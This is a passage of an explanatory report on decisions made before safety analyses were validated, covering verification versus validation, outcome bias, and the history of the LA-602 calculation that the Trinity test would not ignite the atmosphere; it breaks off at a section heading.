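# Decisions made on unvalidated safety analyses: the Trinity test, particle colliders, Challenger and AI laboratories

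## What it means to decide before a safety analysis has been validated

A safety analysis is an argument, a calculation or a set of tests meant to show that an action will not cause a stated harm. Engineers write them for bridges, reactors and aircraft, and they can usually check the analysis against physical tests before the public depends on it. They load the bridge, run the reactor at low power, or fly the aircraft with only a test crew.

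People have sometimes made decisions before a safety analysis was fully validated, or validated at all, when a mistake could have done great harm. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, set off the first nuclear explosion (the Trinity test), relying on a calculation that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The laboratories at Brookhaven, in New York State, and CERN, near Geneva, started new particle colliders after physicists argued that the collisions could not destroy the Earth. In January 1986 NASA, the US space agency, launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather, and all seven people aboard died. AI companies now face a similar problem when they train or release a model based on safety research done quickly and partly by AI systems.

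### A bridge, checked two ways

Suppose an engineer designs a road bridge and calculates that four loaded trucks, parked in the middle, will make the deck sag by 18 millimetres, which the steel can easily take. A colleague redoes the calculation from the same drawings and assumptions and also gets 18. This is verification, which means checking that the engineer carried out the analysis correctly, given its assumptions. Before the bridge opens, the contractor parks four loaded trucks on it and a surveyor measures the sag. This second check is called validation because it compares the analysis with the world, which can be done by measurement, experiment or observed outcomes.

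If the surveyor measures 31 millimetres instead of the predicted 18, the arithmetic may still have been correct. The designer missed something, perhaps soft ground under one pier. The colleague who checked the calculation started from the same assumptions, so he missed it too and would have got 18 however many times he repeated the sums.

The official definitions are similar. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its nuclear safety and security glossary, defines model verification as determining whether a computational model correctly implements the intended conceptual or mathematical model, and model validation as comparing the model's predictions with observations of the real system. NASA (2024), in its standard for models and simulations, also uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which a model's results compare well with the data, or the similar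 system, used to check them. A test with four parked trucks on a warm, dry day validates the bridge calculation for roughly those conditions, but provides little evidence of its accuracy in a flood or a January gale. Analysts can run a model outside its domain of validation, as NASA notes, and it will still produce a result.

All such models leave things out. TU Delft's *Verification, Calibration and Validation*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives the examples of a mass on a spring and a detailed numerical model of a tower, neither of which exactly represents the real structure. A model needs to be accurate enough for the question at hand.

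Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, if that means showing that the model is true. Their argument is mostly logical, since a wrong model can also make a correct prediction. If a model predicts that a deck will sag 18 millimetres and it does, the model could still be wrong, for instance because two errors cancelled out. They prefer "confirmation", which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful comparisons. They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' forecasts with what later happened. None of the models' forecasts were accurate.

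The logic is sound, but a road authority can decide whether to open a bridge without knowing whether the model is true. A load test that comes out as predicted is a good reason to open it. The rest of this report relies only on validation in that weaker sense, as a matter of degree.

There is also the question of whether the colleague who redid the sums was independent. Independent review means a check by people who did not produce the analysis, do not answer to those who did, and have no stake in the result. The IAEA's "independent assessment" is looser. The assessors must not take part directly in the work they assess, but the organisation may run the assessment itself, for its own purposes. An internal audit therefore meets the IAEA's definition, but whether it meets the stricter one depends on who pays and promotes the auditors.

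The burden of proof is on whichever side must make its case for the decision to go its way. With a new bridge, it is on the designer, because the bridge won't open without a convincing analysis. Oreskes and colleagues likewise put it on the modeler when public safety depends on a model, and expect the modeler to show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence stops. But if the bridge has been open for ten years and an inspector starts to worry about a crack, the road stays open unless she can convince somebody to close it. The burden is now on her, although nobody decided to put it there.

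She may also lack the power to delay, meaning the formal or practical ability to stop or postpone the action. The county engineer who signs the certificate has formal power. A crane driver has practical power because he can refuse to lift the last girder in a high wind, which delays the work for at least an afternoon. An inspector who can only write memos has no power of either kind.

### Why validation can come too late

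Some actions can be fully tested only by doing them. For example, nobody could test a nuclear explosion in the open air without setting one off.

The first flight of the space shuttle Columbia, in 1981, is a milder example. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described it in its report on the loss of the same shuttle in 2003. The design rules required that the external fuel tank shed no debris, but debris struck the shuttle and NASA had to replace more than 300 of its tiles. Engineers learned of the debris shower only by flying Columbia with two astronauts aboard, and said afterwards that they would have had a difficult time clearing it for flight if they had known in advance.

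In other cases nobody can make the measurement. An underground store for nuclear waste has to work for far longer than anyone can watch it, and the IAEA concedes that models "cannot be 'validated' for that which cannot be observed". The agency says they must instead be supported by detailed external reviews, comparisons with field and laboratory tests, and comparisons with similar materials and conditions that people can observe. The physicists who reviewed CERN's Large Hadron Collider relied heavily on a similar comparison, with the cosmic rays that have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. Such substitutes can be strong evidence, but they depend on an argument that the observed thing is similar enough to the unobserved one, and that argument can also be wrong.

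In the third situation, the measurement is possible and somebody knows how to make it, but it would take a month and the scheduled date is next week. "We couldn't test it" describes all three situations, but here waiting would allow the measurement itself, so the people who go ahead are choosing to do without it. When no test short of the act exists, waiting gives people only more time to think and perhaps to find better substitutes.

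### What a deadline does to the checking

Suppose a minister is coming to open the bridge on Saturday, and on Monday the contractor learns that he can't get the trucks for the load test until the following week. The team can still redo the arithmetic by Wednesday, so it keeps the verification and drops the validation, even though only the load test could have caught the soft ground.

The project manager also consults fewer people. Explaining the whole design to an outside firm would take days, so the manager asks the colleague who already knows it and accepts its assumptions.

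Once the invitations are out, the burden of proof also shifts from the designer, who had to show that the bridge was safe, to anyone who wants to postpone the opening, who has to show that it is unsafe without the load test. On Monday the missing test was a reason not to open the bridge, but by Friday it prevents anyone from proving that the bridge should stay shut.

It is harder to establish how often real organisations behave like this. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) reported, on the day the findings came out, that the Columbia board had listed schedule pressure among the causes of the 2003 accident, alongside politics, budgets and managerial complacency. But this is only one accident, investigators reconstructed it knowing how it had ended, and a list of causes does not show how much each one contributed. It is safer to check each case for the effects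 in the bridge story than to assume that deadlines always produce them.

Oreskes and colleagues wrote that any scientist asked to validate a predetermined result should be suspicious. They were discussing work on waste disposal sites, where one group had described the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance with the regulations. A public opening date can have much the same effect on the people doing the checks, because everyone knows which result would allow the opening to go ahead on time.

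Not every deadline is reckless. Ambulances have to take a longer route while the bridge stays shut, and anyone who required complete validation of everything would never open a bridge. The decision should account for the harm of waiting as well as the risk of going ahead.

### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply to an atomic test, a collider, a rocket and an AI model:

- What did the analysis claim? "This cannot happen", "the chance is below one in a million" and "it was fine last time" are different claims and need different support.
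- Who checked it, and against what? Ten people who redo the same calculation have verified it ten times and validated it zero times.
- What fixed the date? Some dates come from nature, such as a tide or the position of a planet. People set most of the others, and people can move them.
- Who could have delayed, and at what cost? The cost includes what a delay would have done to everyone else and also what it would have done to the career of the person who asked for it.

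The answers differ from case to case. The Trinity ignition analysis was right, but few people checked it. Physicists examined the safety of the Large Hadron Collider at length and under little time pressure. On a teleconference the night before the Challenger launch, engineers gave a correct warning and managers overruled them. Depending on the case chosen, the lesson could be "trust the physicists" or "always listen to the worried engineer".

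### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts judge a decision by whether it made sense given what was at stake and what the decision makers knew or could have found out, rather than by its outcome, which depends partly on luck. The fact that the atmosphere did not burn therefore doesn't show that the Trinity decision was good, nor does Challenger's breakup alone show that the launch decision was bad.

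People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition to 20 students. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, found the effect again. In a later experiment of their own, Baron and Hershey found that the outcome swayed ratings even among participants who said it should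 not matter.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the problem of learning from a near miss. Participants imagined a fellow student who draws a card from a deck with an unknown mix of colors, then switches to an ordinary deck for a second draw, winning $20 for each red card. Drawing black from the unknown deck is a reason to switch and drawing red is a reason to stay, so a student who switches after losing is a better decision maker than one who switches after winning. Participants nevertheless favored the winner. When the student won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

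Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which outcomes are informative. An outsider who does not know what the decision makers knew can reasonably treat a disaster, such as a space shuttle accident, as initial evidence that they decided badly. In a long series of similar decisions, the results also give some evidence about the odds.

You learn very little from a single good result, though. Suppose an observer before the Trinity test thought it equally likely that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere and that it had a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The atmosphere then survives the test. That outcome had at least a 99% chance under either view, so the observer's belief that ignition was impossible should rise from 50% to about 50.3%.

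Even a run of successes can mislead managers about risk. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counted two fatal accidents in the shuttle's 113 flights, a rate no airline could accept. All 24 flights before Challenger returned safely, but if every flight carried that risk, there was still about a 65% chance of such a record. Seventeen years after Challenger, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board still found the shuttle's managers and engineers "clearly overconfident", with safety margins as thin as ever.

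Outcomes also affect how much anyone can later find out about a decision. Governments rarely set up commissions to study decisions that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey point out. A presidential commission investigated the Challenger launch. The people who relied on the ignition calculation turned out to be right, and no such body ever questioned them, which is partly why the record of how they checked it is much thinner.

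## The calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the year before the Los Alamos laboratory opened, J. Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. Teller was more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and can also release energy. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), his interest began in 1941, when the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion could ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

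Teller raised the fear at Berkeley that a bomb hot enough to ignite deuterium might also ignite the air (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The group worried mostly about nitrogen, which makes up most of the atmosphere, and also about nitrogen fusing with the hydrogen in water vapour. Bethe estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so he had no data to rule it out.

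### How air could burn

The physicists at Berkeley feared that the bomb could heat the nearby air until nitrogen nuclei fused, and that the energy released would heat the next layer of air until its nitrogen fused too. Fire spreads across a sheet of paper in a similar way, as each burning strip gives the next enough heat to light it. If the paper is damp, the burning strip loses heat faster than it produces it, and the fire goes out.

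Two nitrogen nuclei are very hard to fuse. Each carries seven positive charges, so they repel each other, and the repulsion grows as they approach. The nuclear force overcomes it and pulls them together only when they almost touch. The energy they need to get that close, called the Coulomb barrier, is between 8 and 9 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single particles). Burning one molecule of natural gas releases about 9 electronvolts, roughly a million times less.

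Physicists also express extreme temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion kelvin. Nuclei without enough energy to clear the barrier still have a small chance of fusing by quantum tunnelling through it, but this chance drops steeply as their energy falls.

Physicists express the likelihood of fusion as a cross section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The unit is the barn, equal to 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. If the cross section doubles, so does the rate of fusion.

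The heated air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Air this hot is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it slows down and emits an X-ray, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Most of the X-rays fly straight out of the heated air, carrying energy away.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Konopinski and Teller, with Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, so nobody at Trinity could have relied on it. There were earlier calculations, and Bethe later told the journalist Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Konopinski's were much better than his own.

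Like the fire in the burning paper, the reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. In LA-602, the three men calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and compared them.

In simplified form, the energy that fusion supplies each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

gain = ½ × n × σ × v × Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy from one reaction. The factor of one half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, v is about 6% of the speed of light. With LA-602's values for σ and Q, the gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second per nucleus.

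Nobody knew the cross section σ. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure, making conservative assumptions so that errors would fall on the safe side. They set σ at 2 barns, roughly its value if nuclei fused whenever they touched. In one version of the calculation, they applied this figure at every energy, as if there were no Coulomb barrier. In the other, they reduced it below the barrier with the tunnelling formula that Teller and George Gamow had used before the war to study how stars burn. The two versions agree at very high temperatures, where most collisions have enough energy to clear the barrier.

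LA-602 sets Q at 17.7 MeV, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Most of the other outcomes release less. Two nitrogen nuclei can also merge into silicon, which releases more, but this is rare and the extra energy leaves as gamma rays, which do not keep the air hot. LA-602 treats every reaction as releasing the full 17.7 MeV and, in its basic comparison, assumes that all of this energy stays where the reaction happened.

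They also considered some less obvious ways a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. An explosion over the ocean could add a great deal of hydrogen to the air as steam, but they judged that reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen would not add significantly to the total they had already assumed. The particles produced by one fusion reaction might also react with fresh nitrogen. They did have some measurements for neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen, and even the peak cross-sections were only about an eighth of a barn.

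The losses take two steps to calculate, because the nuclei hold most of the energy from fusion but the electrons emit most of the radiation. Nuclei exchange energy quickly with one another but much more slowly with electrons, which are thousands of times lighter, so the electrons stay a good deal cooler than the nuclei. For each temperature of the nuclei, the three men first found the electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it, then used it to find the rate of loss.

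An obvious objection is that the X-rays might not escape. Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was opaque in its first milliseconds and held its heat in. LA-602 answers the objection in part of a sentence. Trapped radiation has to fill the space it is in, which takes an enormous amount of energy at these temperatures. Standard radiation constants are enough to check this. If all the nitrogen in a cubic metre of air fused, at 17.7 MeV per reaction, and none of the energy escaped, the radiation there would settle at about 17 million kelvin, far too cool to keep nitrogen fusing at any useful rate. By comparison, a temperature of 10 MeV is 116 billion kelvin.

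### A safety factor of 1.6

LA-602 divides the rate at which the air loses energy by the rate at which it gains energy from fusion, and calls the result the "safety factor". If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out.

With the Coulomb barrier included, the safety factor is in the thousands at the lower end of the temperatures considered, because hardly any nuclei can fuse. It falls quickly as the air gets hotter and more collisions overcome the barrier, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. In their abstract, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this fall the only disquieting feature of their result.

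The factor of 1.6 is smaller than a designer would want even for a footbridge, but the two margins are hard to compare because LA-602 had already made very cautious assumptions. The gain is proportional to the cross section, which LA-602 took to be 2 barns. If the true value was 1 barn and everything else stayed the same, the factor would be 3.2. The cross section would have to be 3.2 barns, an area considerably larger than the nuclei themselves, to bring the factor down to 1.

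The estimate of energy losses is the weaker part of this defence. The three men chose a deliberately pessimistic cross section, but they calculated the bremsstrahlung from theory, as accurately as they could. If the real losses at 10 MeV had been 40% smaller than they calculated, the factor would have dropped just below 1, unless their pessimistic assumptions about the reaction made up the difference. However, they left out a second kind of loss at this stage, inverse Compton scattering, in which X-rays escaping a large ball of hot air take energy from fast electrons and so cool them faster. This effect becomes more important as the ball grows, and LA-602 concludes that it would stop a spreading reaction within a distance that is small compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

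### How large a bomb it would take

The analysis so far assumes that the air has already been heated to 10 MeV. LA-602 also works out what it would take to heat the air that much, and this second argument has a much larger margin for error.

A very small hot spot won't do, because the alpha particles would fly out of it before they had passed on their energy. LA-602 puts the distance they travel in such hot air at about 57 metres, so the bomb has to heat a sphere of at least that radius. The sums go as follows:

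- A sphere of air 57 metres in radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons.
- At 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei together hold 6 × 10³² MeV. The cooler electrons bring the total to about 9.5 × 10³² MeV.
- A kilogram of uranium or plutonium yields roughly 6 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus in it splits.
- Dividing the energy needed by the energy per kilogram gives about 1.5 million kilograms.

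The yield per kilogram is a little high. At 200 MeV per fission, the usual round figure today, a kilogram releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV and the answer rises to 1.9 million kilograms. The difference hardly matters, because the Trinity explosion, which Wiescher and Langanke put at 20 kilotons of TNT, released only as much energy as the complete fission of about 1 kilogram of plutonium.

The real shortfall was larger still, because the calculation assumes that all the bomb's energy heats the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy could do so and that the rest would go into radiation. On that basis, the bomb would need to fission about 150 million kilograms of material. They also left out other effects that would have made ignition harder, again because they wanted any error to overstate the danger.

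The size margin is smaller for another possible reaction, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into carbon and oxygen. These nuclei carry more charge than alpha particles and stop much sooner, so a sphere of air only about 7 metres in radius would be large enough. That is roughly 540 times less air, and it reduces the requirement to about 3,000 kilograms of fully fissioned material, or about 67 megatons of TNT. Trinity was still thousands of times too small. The Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961 came close in total energy, at about 50 megatons, although no bomb could deliver all of its energy as heat to a ball of air that small. The balance of energy gains and losses still protects the atmosphere in this case, because the carbon and oxygen reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, which would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7.

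LA-602 gives two arguments that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first, based on the size of the bomb, would hold even if the cross section were badly wrong, but it weakens as bombs get bigger. The second, that heated air would lose energy faster than it gained it, applies to a bomb of any size, but its margin is thin and it depends on the physics being right. Both arguments held for Trinity, the first by a very wide margin.

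Wiescher and Langanke read LA-602 as leaving a potential danger from much larger bombs. They quote its statement that the temperatures in question could not be reached without bombs far bigger than those then under consideration. But the abstract adds that even with bombs of the necessary size, Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible, so the three men did not think the atmosphere was safe only because bombs were small.

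### The doubts at the end of the report

The last page is more cautious than the abstract. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that there remained a "distant" chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself. They had analysed a fairly simple process, in which a heated region of air passes its energy to the next, and had not shown that this was the only way air could burn.

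They also pointed out that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. If all the nitrogen within 300 metres fused, it would release the energy of about 1.5 million megatons of TNT, some 30,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba. Showing that a reaction would eventually stop was therefore not enough to establish safety. The safety factor applies to this smaller disaster as well, since a reaction that loses energy faster than it gains it will not spread that far.

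They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spreading was even less likely. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

This is an honest claim, but a different one from "it cannot happen". Verification could not confirm the cross section, which was a guess on the safe side, or rule out a mode of burning that nobody had thought of. The cross section needed an experiment that fired nitrogen nuclei at one another in an accelerator, which would not endanger the atmosphere. Nobody had done this when the Trinity bomb went off, or when LA-602 came out a year later.

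### Measurements at Oak Ridge

The question became more pressing as the bombs grew. Hydrogen bombs of up to 20 megatons released about a thousand times as much energy as Trinity. Some tests took place underwater, where there is much more hydrogen than in air. Fusion products also stop sooner in water because it is denser, so a smaller hot region might be enough to ignite it. According to Wiescher and Langanke, scientists even considered whether the oxygen in seawater could fuse.

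In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the missing cross sections, for nitrogen on nitrogen, oxygen on oxygen and other pairs of medium-heavy nuclei. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who worked on it and later became the laboratory's director, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the numbers mattered. This secrecy may have accidentally reduced bias, because experimenters who didn't know which answer their employer hoped for had less reason to lean towards it.

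Zucker and his colleagues found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. This finding validated the assumption, which was intended to err on the safe side and did. Later data suggest a cross section of at most about 1 barn, which would make the lowest safety factor at least 3.

The measurements settled the most important number in the calculation of energy gain, but they did not directly test the radiation losses at 10 MeV or whether air might burn in some more complicated way.

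The bomb tests also provide evidence, but it is weaker than it seems. No bomb has ignited the air or the sea, not even the Tsar Bomba, which was some 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity. But Wiescher and Langanke say that the bombs heated the air only to a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times cooler than 10 MeV. The predicted safety margin at those temperatures was already enormous, so the tests confirmed LA-602 where it was least in doubt and showed little about the region where the safety factor falls to 1.6. Wiescher made a similar point in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), saying that "the limits were luckily never tested". He thinks that the atmosphere is too thin to burn in any case, and that the early models proved "pretty good", although nobody knew at the time how reliable they were.

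### The Livermore calculation of 1979

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, returned to the possibility of other modes of burning. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, they worked out what any layer of air or liquid would need to carry a nuclear detonation over an unlimited distance. This was more general than the question LA-602 had addressed, which was whether a bomb would ignite the air around it. They covered two kinds of detonation, one in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter and one in which the matter is much hotter. LA-602 had mainly considered the second. They also allowed for chains of fusion reactions, in which the products of one reaction help to set off the next.

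They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could carry such a detonation "under any circumstances". They also calculated that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one could burn, but only if an explosion of about 20 million megatons, equal to 400,000 Tsar Bombas, set it off.

This result was much stronger than the one from 1946, and it answered much of the worry about unknown modes of burning. But it was still a calculation, and it was not a strictly independent review because it came from a weapons laboratory that Teller had helped to found. The best reasons to believe it are that it agrees with LA-602 by a more general route and that by 1979 physicists had decades of measurements of the reactions involved.

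In the 1970s, a writer named H. C. Dudley warned of an "ultimate catastrophe" and repeated a published figure of slightly under three chances in a million. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He was right that probability did not apply to the atmosphere itself, which either could burn or could not. But the physicists could have made a mistake, and in 1946 Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had been careful not to put the chance of that at zero.

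The bombs did change the nitrogen in the air in one way that the 1946 analysis left out. Neutrons released by fission turned some of it into carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon. By the 1960s, weapons tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

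## Who checked the ignition calculation and who could have stopped the Trinity test

LA-602 came out more than a year after the explosion, so historians have to use memoirs, interviews and a few letters to reconstruct what the people at Trinity relied on. Most of the witnesses gave their accounts years or decades later.

### The wartime work, 1942 to 1945

At Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller raised his fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility", as Bethe told Horgan, and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton met his train and drove him to a holiday home on Otsego Lake in Michigan, where they discussed it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943 and has Oppenheimer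 leaving from Los Alamos. The earlier date is more likely, because Bethe placed the whole episode in 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory opened.

Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. He said that his own estimate quickly convinced Teller, and also Oppenheimer once he was back from Michigan. John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says Bethe went away and returned an hour later to say "rubbish", though the hour may be an embellishment. In a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, Bethe said he hadn't believed the idea "from the first minute" and that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered making the trip.

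Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that when he and Oppenheimer met at the lake, they decided further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not burn. Nobody ran those experiments before the Trinity test.

The theoretical work continued after Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. Teller put Konopinski on the problem, and Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" coming out of it. One of these may be a report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943. They never published it, and historians know it only from later references, which call it LA-001. That number is puzzling because Serber (1992), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, gives the number LA-1 to the notes from the lectures that the physicist Robert Serber gave when the laboratory opened in April 1943, and calls them the first technical document Los Alamos issued. LA-001 may have belonged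 to a different series, or somebody may have confused the two reports.

We therefore know what the wartime physicists concluded but not how they reached that conclusion. LA-602 may repeat the reasoning of 1943 or improve on it. Nobody can say whether anyone had calculated a lowest safety factor of 1.6 by July 1945, or whether the wartime calculation exaggerated the dangers as carefully as the later one did. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote that energy losses would exceed energy production at any temperature "by a reasonable factor", and that "science and common sense" ruled out ignition. But his technical history doesn't settle the matter, because he was writing in 1947, when LA-602 already existed.

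### How good the checking was

Bethe checked Teller's reasoning and found mistakes in it, and Konopinski then worked through the problem in much greater detail. Both were very good at this kind of physics, and their work was real verification. According to Serber, Bethe and Oppenheimer's group were both trying to explain how stars burn in the late 1930s. Oppenheimer's group couldn't get the explanation to work because colleagues at Caltech had given him a wrong measurement of a nitrogen reaction. Bethe had no measurement, but he correctly guessed how the reaction should go.

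However, the same physicists were badly wrong about another fusion problem. In 1942 they thought a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but they later found it was very difficult. The error was on the safe side because it made fusion look easier than it is, but it shows how far off a quick estimate could be. Serber also recalled that Oppenheimer's prewar papers were right in the essentials but might be off by "a factor of π or something like that". Oppenheimer did not do the ignition calculation, but a factor of π is about twice the narrowest margin in LA-602, so an error that physicists forgave in a journal letter could have mattered here.

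The checks were not strictly independent. Everyone who made them worked for the bomb project, and Teller, who had raised the fear, chose the man who investigated it and later signed the report with him. The checks also relied on the same theory of how nuclei fuse, so they could have shared an error without anyone noticing.

Secrecy made outside review impossible, but the scientists at Los Alamos could talk to one another unusually freely. The historian Richard Rhodes writes in his introduction to Serber's book that Oppenheimer persuaded the army to allow this. The openness probably helped. Serber had heard that Gregory Breit, who ran the bomb design work before Oppenheimer and kept everything very secret, had estimates of the bomb's size and yield that were wrong by orders of magnitude.

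If Bethe remembered correctly, the project never showed its ignition calculations to Compton, an ideal reviewer who was already worried about the question. Compton had won his Nobel Prize for showing how X-rays scatter off electrons, and Wiescher and Langanke call him the leading expert on how very hot atmospheres cool. LA-602 depends on that physics, including an effect named after him. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's own calculations or Konopinski's, and that the question kept "spooking in his mind" after the war.

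The missing measurement would have been hard to get. Oak Ridge built an accelerator for it in the 1950s, but doing so in wartime might have taken years or taken people away from the bomb. Los Alamos used its experiments to find out whether the bomb would work at all. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history from the laboratory itself, describes hundreds of tests of the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. On 14 July 1945, two days before Trinity, the physicist Edward Creutz set off a full-size copy of the device without the plutonium. The first results suggested that the real bomb would fail. Bethe rechecked the data within hours and concluded that it would probably work.

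Those priorities were reasonable for people who thought the bomb was far more likely to fail than to end the world. But they validated the bomb much more thoroughly than the claim that it could not ignite the atmosphere.

### Bethe and Teller on how sure they were

In 1991 Horgan asked Bethe whether, while watching Trinity, he had been completely certain that the atmosphere would not catch fire. Bethe said yes. He had worried instead about the initiator, a small part he had helped design, which had to supply neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction.

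On 31 October 1945, three and a half months after the Trinity test, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, igniting the atmosphere. He added that he thought the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

Teller had a motive for putting it this way. He wanted the United States to build the Super, which looked safer if Trinity had been the risky step. Bethe had a motive too, since by 1991 he had spent years trying to discredit a story he thought was nonsense. I would not rely heavily on either man's memory of his own confidence, but Teller's letter has the advantage that he wrote it that autumn and knew the calculation as well as anybody.

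Both answers hold that the air could not burn, but they differ on how confident the physicists were entitled to be in 1945. Between July and October, three atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere, and Teller evidently thought that physicists had needed more faith in their theory before the first explosion than afterward.

### The "three in a million" story

The figure of slightly under three in a million, which Dudley repeated in the 1970s, appears in many accounts of Trinity as the reason the physicists went ahead. The physicist Max Tegmark has named a proposed measure of AI risk the "Compton constant" after Compton, who is supposed to have given the figure.

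Compton wrote in his memoir that without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, they "must never be made", but he gave no numerical limit. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes this passage through Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. A number appeared three years after the memoir, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to her article, which Inside Science quotes directly, Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had proved the chances of such a disaster to be more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower.

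Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of the three in one million in Buck's own text. Somebody probably swapped the numbers.

The two versions of Compton's condition also differ on who has the burden of proof. In the memoir, the bomb builders must show that ignition cannot happen, so an unfinished calculation would have stopped the project. In Buck's article, the project goes ahead unless somebody proves that the danger exceeds a limit, so it would have continued even if nobody had finished the calculation.

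Bethe rejected the number but gave two different explanations for it. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 the physicist Adrian Kent asked him about it through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because he never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. Nautilus casts more doubt on Buck's account. It questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word.

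The number did not come from LA-602, whoever produced it. Kent points out that the report contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no results that could be used to derive one. Converting the safety factor into a probability would require knowing how likely the physicists were to be wrong about the energy gains and losses, which they never tried to estimate.

Kent also takes the threshold seriously as evidence of what Compton might have found acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, not counting future generations. Kent notes that the threshold seems to have caused no controversy among Buck's readers in 1959.

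### The date and the people who could have moved it

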